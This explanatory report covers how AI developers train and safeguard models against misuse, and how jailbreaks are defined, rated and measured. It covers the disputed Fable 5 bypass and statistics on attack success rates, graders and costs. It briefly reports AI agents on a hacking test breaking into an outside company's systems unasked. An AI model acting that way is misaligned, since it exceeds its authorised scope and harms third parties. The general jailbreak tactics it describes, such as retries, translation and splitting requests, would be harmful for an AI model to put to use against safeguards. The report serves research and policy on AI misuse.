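# Safety training and the prevention of misuse: what repeated failure across AI developers implies

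## What safety training, safeguards and misuse are

Companies that build large AI models try to prevent misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, and add filters, access rules and monitoring. Testers inside and outside the companies have found ways past these measures at every major developer, though the effort required varied enormously.

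That record raises two questions. Does failure at every developer show that misuse is very hard to prevent? And does it show that alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models do what people want, also help people who want to misuse those models? "Safeguards" and "alignment" each refer to more than one thing, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

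The developers in this report are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and their models change every few months or faster. Anthropic released its two current models on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and several new Chinese models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in September, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). xAI's Grok 4.5 was on the market by July, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested it for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Published tests usually lag a version or two behind the products, so a result for Fable 5 may not hold for Fable 5.2.

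### From base model to refusing model

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Being useful is not part of that objective. Early base models had no built-in way of following instructions, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote another question about socks and then answered that one in the voice of a Zen master. It was continuing the text, and text that opens with one question often goes on to a second.

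The rest of this section uses one example request: "This web server has a security flaw. Write a program that uses the flaw to break in." A base model might write the program, but it might just as easily produce three more sentences of the same sort, as in an exam paper, or a forum reply telling the writer to go away. A skilled user can steer it, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the request. A base model has never learned to refuse anything, so any protection it offers comes from being awkward to use.

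The next stage turns the base model into one that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, did this in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number for how much people would like it.
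3. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, was much easier to use. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In 2022, training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, but reinforcement learning runs have since become big undertakings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post on the safeguards for its Astra model, describes the company pausing and then restarting a large one. Today's later stages of training can therefore add abilities as well as change how a model uses the ones it already has.

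Human ranking is slow and expensive, so developers can give much of the judging to another AI model that follows written principles. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The principles can be general. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, training after the base stage aims to produce an assistant that behaves in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

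A model trained only to follow instructions responds to the break-in request by writing the program as well as it can. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT produce harmful answers when users asked for them. They called this perhaps its greatest limitation, and noted that making such models better at following intentions also made them easier to misuse. A model that follows instructions and does not refuse is now called helpful-only. Developers still make such versions for testing. Anthropic had to use one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, because the finished model refused the tasks.

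Developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse. The example answers include polite refusals of dangerous requests, the rankings put a refusal above a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning also pushes the model toward refusing. This is called safety training, and it changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. The practice is common. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, describes training the model to refuse requests likely to lead to foreseeable harm, with special attention to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

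Ouyang and colleagues left this stage for later work because whether an answer does harm depends on how it is used, which is still true. A security team may want the break-in program to prove to its managers that the flaw is serious, but a thief would type the same request. The training has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the text often doesn't show how the answer will be used.

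Partly for that reason, developers no longer train for refusal alone. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* listed "safe completion" among its new training methods, in which the model gives as much of an answer as it safely can. For the break-in request, the model might explain how this type of flaw works and how to patch it, but leave out the working attack. The document also listed deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and the instruction hierarchy, which teaches it to put the developer's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's later *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* judged the model both on how safely it handled unsafe requests and on how rarely it refused harmless ones.

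### The layers around the model

All of this happens inside the model. "Safeguards" is a broader term for every measure against misuse, including safety training. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) separates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts the technical measures by where they act as a prompt passes through the system. A filter can screen the prompt before it reaches the model. Safety instructions can sit in the system prompt, the hidden text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, other methods intervene while the model is writing, and a last filter checks the finished answer. The scheme leaves out access rules and account bans, which apply to the customer rather than the prompt, but they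 matter a good deal in a commercial product.

If someone sends the break-in request to one of today's products, the response depends first on who is asking. A security organisation can apply to Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, where the request may go through. The general public gets Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra, opening advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

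For a member of the public, the request next meets a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests, reasoning or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Fable 5, the version released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing a program that exploits a flaw | Block, until better controls can confirm who is asking |
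| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Often allow, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Repairing a known flaw | Allow |

The break-in request falls in the second row. The uneven treatment in the third row comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifier to pass only requests that look clearly safe, and accepts that this will block some harmless work.

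When a safeguard blocks a model from answering a question, another model can answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how, when Fable 5 came out, flagged questions went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon encountered these "fallbacks" when they asked ordinary health questions, such as what a set of lab results meant. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. Every layer of safeguards interferes with some legitimate use, which limits how strict developers can make it.

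Suppose instead that the sender disguises the request as coursework and the classifier lets it through. The model can still decline, which safety training teaches it to do. If it starts on the program anyway, monitors can check its reasoning before the answer appears, and OpenAI has added classifiers that examine the activity inside the network. A filter on the output can still catch the finished program. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards, and some jailbreaks work on most of the harmful requests in a field.

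The slower layers act after the model has answered. OpenAI uses what it calls offline detection, and its monitoring now covers a wider span of activity on risky accounts. The wider span helps against a person who splits the break-in program into twenty small questions that each look innocent. If OpenAI concludes that the person is dangerous, it can close the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post. A ban mostly hurts attackers who need many attempts, because it cannot take back an answer they already have.

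### Why the model and the product need separate verdicts

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (parameters), so they have had the same safety training. Anthropic sells them with different classifiers and access rules. If the break-in request fails on Fable and succeeds on Mythos, those safeguards account for the whole difference.

A product can be robust even if the trained model inside it is not, because the classifiers may be stopping harmful requests that the model would have answered. A test that fails to get past the product's safeguards is therefore evidence that the product is robust, but provides little evidence that safety training works. Similarly, getting a harmful answer after removing the outer safeguards reveals a weakness in the model, but much less about what a member of the public could get from the product.

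The gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The download includes the model's safety training but not the developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans, which operate on the developer's servers.

Developers' own wording can blur these distinctions. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive" safeguards and elsewhere as having none. The second description must refer only to the outer layers, since the card also reports how Mythos 5.1 responds to harmful requests and treats the helpful-only version as separate. The card does state which configuration each evaluation used, and some outside testers receive the model both with and without its harmlessness training.

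### Misuse, misalignment and two meanings of "aligned"

Misuse involves a person with bad intentions, while misalignment involves an AI system pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo summarized the usual distinction as between humans using AIs to do bad things and AIs deciding on their own to do them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes malicious use from loss of control.

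A break-in that involves AI can be misuse or misalignment. If a thief asks a model for a program to break into a system and gets it, that is misuse. OpenAI recounts an incident in which AI agents working on a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack that company, so the incident counts as misalignment.

The distinction helps in sorting defences, although Ngo raised it in order to propose dropping it as not useful. Refusing a thief's request does nothing to stop an agent that breaks in unasked, so OpenAI lists separate protections for the two dangers, though both lists include classifiers. Some cases involve both dangers, such as when a criminal sets an agent loose and it goes further than the criminal wanted.

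*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that reducing one of these risks can increase the other. It uses "alignment" in the narrow sense of intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its designers or users want. It sets aside the ethical question of which values a system ought to have. A system has value alignment if it acts on good values, even when that means refusing its user.

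Suppose an assistant works for an extortionist who wants to get into a hospital's payment system. If it understands the job, has no aims of its own, hides nothing from its employer and does the work well, its intent alignment with the extortionist is perfect, but its value alignment is dreadful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same point about future systems more capable than people. They argue that a fully aligned system pursues the goals of the humans it serves, even when those goals are malicious.

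Their phrase "designers or users" covers two groups that may want different things. When a commercial model refuses to help the extortionist, it does what the developer wants rather than what the user wants. Refusal training can therefore be a form of intent alignment in which the developer's intentions take priority. It gives no protection against a developer with bad intentions, and little against someone who downloads the weights and retrains them, because that person has taken the developer's place. A model with good values would refuse those people too, provided that its values survived the retraining.

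Actual training fits neither ideal exactly. Ouyang and colleagues noted that instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values all differ, and said that for simplicity they had aimed at the user's inferred intention. But they measured the preferences of their contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time and worked from instructions the researchers had written.

Developers today often use "alignment" in the broader sense. Anthropic counts cooperation with misuse against a model in its alignment assessment, so an assistant that loyally helps an extortionist would score badly, even though it is aligned with its user under Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's definition. The claim that better alignment makes misuse easier is at least plausible if "alignment" means serving whoever gives the instructions, but it is nearly self-contradictory if the word includes refusing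 to help criminals.

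## What counts as breaking a safeguard

The word "jailbreak" can describe any way of getting past a model's safeguards, however little or much the attacker gains. It could mean coaxing a model into revealing its system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't try to prevent because it publishes those prompts itself. It could also mean finding a trick that makes the same model write ransomware, break into a bank's network and hide the evidence.

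People also disagree about whether particular cases count. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A similar argument that month, over a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

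### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. A thief robbing a company through its network has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, move from machine to machine and avoid detection. A universal jailbreak could help with all of these steps. With a narrow one, the thief gets help with one step and needs another jailbreak for the next, and every failed attempt gives the AI developer's monitoring another chance to spot the account.

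Testers agree on that idea but apply different criteria. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, sets no percentage. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies the term to attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests" for a given model. A shorter version of AISI's definition refers to a range of request *categories*, which would be a harder test to meet. AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, a quality condition absent from FAR.AI's threshold. Anthropic also gives no number, describing a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities".

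Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests about hacking, and one technique gets answers to 60 of them. The technique is not universal by FAR.AI's rule, though AISI or Anthropic could reasonably say that it is. Suppose another technique gets answers to 80 but degrades the model so much that half of the answers are useless. It would pass a test that only counts answers, but its results would be well below the quality AISI describes. Two testers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same model has a universal jailbreak, without either being wrong.

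The domain matters at least as much as the threshold. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. A headline reporting that this model was jailbroken in ten minutes would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone worried about bioweapons. AISI also found that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak, because the safeguards did not cover them.

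A model's answer to a harmful request is also not necessarily dangerous. AISI points out that a high rate of compliance does not show that the information is correct or that a novice could use it.

### The safety margin and its price

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic's safety margin is the range of harmless requests, close to the boundary with harmful ones, that its classifiers block anyway. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

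A wide margin blocks many harmless requests. Suppose a million requests about code arrive in a day and 100 are harmful. A relaxed classifier might miss 10 of the harmful ones and wrongly block 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000 requests. A stricter one might miss only 2 but wrongly block 5 percent, or about 50,000. It catches eight more harmful requests but adds about 40,000 of these wrongly blocked requests, called false positives. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small increase in the rate of false positives affects many people. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the eight requests would have done.

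The margin also acts as a buffer, because a weak jailbreak may get a request only slightly past the boundary, where the answers are mostly harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which reaches something the company really wants to block. A stricter product can collect more reported jailbreaks, because getting one of these mostly harmless answers counts as a jailbreak only if the developer blocks it.

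Many Fable 5 users complained that its safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic itself acknowledged. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter in June saying the protections were so aggressive that people in the field joked about them on launch day. Such safeguards hinder people who defend computer systems, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

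### Anthropic's severity scale

Software security has a common method for rating vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar method for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It developed the draft with partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work.

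The scale has five levels, which run from CJS-0, for a jailbreak that is merely worth knowing about, up to CJS-4, for a critical one. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker AI models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
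| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

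Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, whereas ease of weaponization is about skill in handling language models. A jailbreak could therefore be fiddly to use and still give an expert hacker something new. Poor output also reduces capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the three.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, assessors can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They might raise it when no fix is in sight, or when the jailbreak has already led to the discovery of a critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive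 tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a database attack that common tutorials already teach rates CJS-0.

In one example, Anthropic asks how serious it would be, at different times, if someone jailbroke a model to make it find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, the attacker would have gained a way into countless systems whose owners had no defence ready. The capability gain would be large, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could find the flaw. Breadth might still be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, but the rule about critical flaws in widely used software would let the assessor raise the level anyway. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker would learn nothing new even though the model did exactly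 the same thing. The capability gain would be zero, so the rating would be CJS-0.

The scale therefore measures added danger, and is a poor measure of whether a safeguard worked. A jailbreak can defeat every layer of a product's defences and still rate CJS-0. Added danger probably matters most to a government deciding whether to step in, but a study of how hard it is to stop a model from answering would count CJS-0 cases as failures too.

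Another difficulty with the moving baseline is that a jailbreak's level can drop because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards, even if nobody has repaired anything. Anthropic's baseline includes widely available AI models, but the draft leaves unclear whether a rival's model counts only as sold or also after an easy jailbreak. The difference could be large, because FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. If easily jailbroken rivals count, every developer can cite the weakest product on the market to justify rating its own failures as minor.

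### How a bypass took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had approved the release.

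Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export control law. The order barred every foreign national from accessing either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

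Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the breadth of the order unprecedented. The government had not published the order or its reasons when that analysis was written. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

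David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which he presented as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

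The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak. The company was also in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected retaliation. The order is therefore weak evidence of how bad the bypass was.

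Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company argued that if a finding like this were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release anything. When it later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

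Most of the outside security experts who spoke up took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), and she described the prompts as drawing on capabilities that defenders need. The open letter organised by Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, argued instead that the controls should be lifted because defenders were losing a useful tool. Its signers, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but wrote that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks."

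The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic. The company had held back the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release, then advertised the safeguards that made Fable safe to sell. Girnus argued that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

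The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department said officials had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, as DW reported. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

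It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The prediction about defenders looks right. The 99 percent figure is evidence against the prediction that the problem couldn't be fixed, but it covers only the technique Amazon reported, not variations on it.

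### How serious the bypass was

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so the capability gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0. If there had been even a small capability gain, the total would also have included scores for ease and discoverability. Both would have been high, because Moussouris described the technique as simple and the publicity had made it easy to find.

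The figure of zero depends on what the researchers tried. Getting Fable to find easy flaws proves only that the technique works for easy flaws, which other models could already find. Sacks's description implies a more serious gap that would let a user reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic's review found no sign of that, and Kahn drew the same conclusion from Moussouris's account. Nobody in government has published evidence against them. Based on the public record, the bypass was probably minor.

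The classifier still failed by Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic described what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work that the classifier had blocked out of caution, which fits most of what Amazon found. But Anthropic's list of what Fable's classifiers should stop, published a few days later, includes developing exploits, and in one case Fable had written code that demonstrated an exploit. The failure is less dangerous because the eight other models could do the same.

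Anthropic also had a large stake in its account of events, because its newest products were off the market and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It ran the comparison with weaker models itself, chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and then led the drafting of a scale whose zero rule would put the episode at the bottom. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is good evidence, but it comes through Anthropic. The comparison is more persuasive than most of this because Anthropic named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat it.

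Outside researchers have run into the same conflict of interest elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those developers before release.

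## How robustness to misuse is measured

The argument over Fable 5 concerned a single bypass, but testers need numbers to compare whole products, or this year's model with last year's. They mostly measure how often a model refuses undisguised harmful requests, how often attacks succeed, and how many expert hours or how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. These results depend heavily on the test setup, so the same product can look safe on one measure and weak on another.

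### Plain requests

The simplest test is to ask openly for something harmful and count the refusals. It identifies products with little protection, but nearly all the leading commercial models do well on it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's rankings, put 360 harmful requests to four leading models, ten times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360. But when the testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 18 were universal against Gemini and none against GPT-5.6 Sol.

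A refusal rate also doesn't distinguish between requests the model refused and requests that outer safeguards blocked. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, but Anthropic's outer safeguards blocked them all before the model could respond, so the test didn't measure Fable's safety training.

A test of robustness can also be flawed because some of its requests are not clearly misuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published set of 160 "forbidden" requests, which various models had answered 31 to 52 percent of the time. One of the requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

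### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets the model to fulfil. Many tests count a request as fulfilled if any one of several attempts works, so the rate is not the share of attempts that succeed. It can depend more on the number of attempts than on the quality of the attack.

If each try at a particular request succeeds independently with chance s, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − s)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

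| Chance per try (s) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that answers a harmful request once in a hundred tries will look safe to a tester who asks only once, but an attacker who asks a hundred times will probably get an answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that did not account for the number of attempts. In one, a new attack scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. Even if each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 percent of the time. They also gave the 160 requests to an older open-weight model, Llama 2, 50 times each without any jailbreak, using a setting that made its answers vary a lot. This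 scored 83 percent. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same model, though with a different grader.

A fair test gives the undisguised request as many tries as the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) comes from a programme that similarly pairs each system's results under attack with its results without one.

The formula fails when tries affect one another. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the request can raise s from one try to the next. A developer can cut s to zero by closing the account after ten suspicious requests. If a model always picks its most likely answer, repeating a refused request word for word produces the same refusal.

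Putting an average success rate into the formula is also a mistake. If every request to model A has a 10 percent chance of success per try, while model B always answers a tenth of the requests and never answers the rest, both score 10 percent on a single try. After ten tries, A has answered about 65 percent of the requests and B is still at 10 percent.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that s varies between requests according to a flexible curve called a beta distribution. The share of requests still unanswered after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^α, where α is estimated from the data. If α is 0.4 and 30 percent of requests are unanswered after 100 tries, about 12 percent will be unanswered after 1,000. If all requests were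 equally hard, the figure would be practically zero. Their method used only 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Some attackers need reliability more than an occasional success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it works on all k tries, which happens with probability s^k, where s is the chance of success on each try. An attack with an 80 percent chance per try is almost certain to work at least once in five tries, but it works all five times only 33 percent of the time. The lower figure matters to an attacker who gets one try at each of five steps, but much less to one who can retry each step until it works.

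Attacks also have adjustable settings, and researchers tend to report the success rate for the best configuration. In an experiment on a small open-weight model, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best of 36 configurations of an attack succeeded on 81 percent of requests, about five times the average. Every request failed to withstand at least one configuration, so even the best configuration's rate understated the success of an attacker who tries all 36.

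### Who decides that an attack worked

Researchers have to judge whether each answer actually fulfils the harmful request. A large test produces thousands of answers, so they usually have software, often another AI model, do the judging.

The choice of grader can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. The crudest grader counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase. By that standard, translating the requests into less common languages worked 96 percent of the time. The rate was 2.7 percent with an AI judge that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the answers, they found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into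 English.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 2 the same 50 undisguised requests 100 times each. The success rate was 100, 80 or 50 percent, depending on the grader. By the researchers' own informal reading, it was about 42 percent.

Graders can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). If the true success rate is a, and the grader catches a share t of real successes and counts a share f of failures as successes, the measured rate is t × a + f × (1 − a).

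Suppose attacks on two products both succeed 50 percent of the time. On the first product, the grader correctly identifies 90 percent of successful attacks but also counts 30 percent of failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60 percent. On the second, it identifies 76 percent of successful attacks and miscounts 16 percent of failed ones, so it reports 46 percent. The grader is right 80 percent of the time on both products, but its errors create a 14-point difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should check a grader separately on each model.

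Repeated attempts make false positives a much larger problem. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each request, a grader that wrongly marks 1 percent of failed attempts as successes would count the attack as successful on about 40 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,642 human labels and found the judges barely better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many tries ranked first before the researchers corrected for false positives and last afterwards. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. But people labeled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges probably do better on a full set of answers.

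FAR.AI's grader errs in the other direction. It counts an answer as a successful jailbreak only if three separate AI checks agree. When Timm and colleagues compared it with people's judgements of 600 answers, it wrongly passed 2.3 percent of failures and missed 23.6 percent of successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because the testers deliberately filled much of their sample with answers the grader had failed, and a strong jailbreak produces fewer of those. Even so, FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

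### Expert hours

Another measure is how long skilled people take to break a product. Xander Davies of AISI used it throughout his December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, but called it "pretty rough". His team took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another that came out six months later.

Davies regarded that as real progress, and it probably was. But the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing that attack. Likewise, if experts spend seven hours finding a jailbreak and then publish it, the next person may not need to spend any time finding it.

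The experts also get better at attacking. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. An hour of the team's work should therefore achieve more now than it did two years ago, and a product could become much more robust without taking longer to break. The number of hours needed to break a product is most informative when the same people test several products at about the same date.

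### The price of a universal jailbreak

Money is easier to compare, particularly when software searches for the attacks. Suppose a share p of candidate attacks works and each costs c to try. An attacker who picks candidates at random will need 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a success is c/p.

FAR.AI assembled its 1,000 random candidates from a set of 67 techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 candidates, or about one in 16, were universal jailbreaks. Finding one cost an average of $58, which implies about $3.70 per candidate tried. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was one in 56 and the average cost was $278, or about $5 per candidate.

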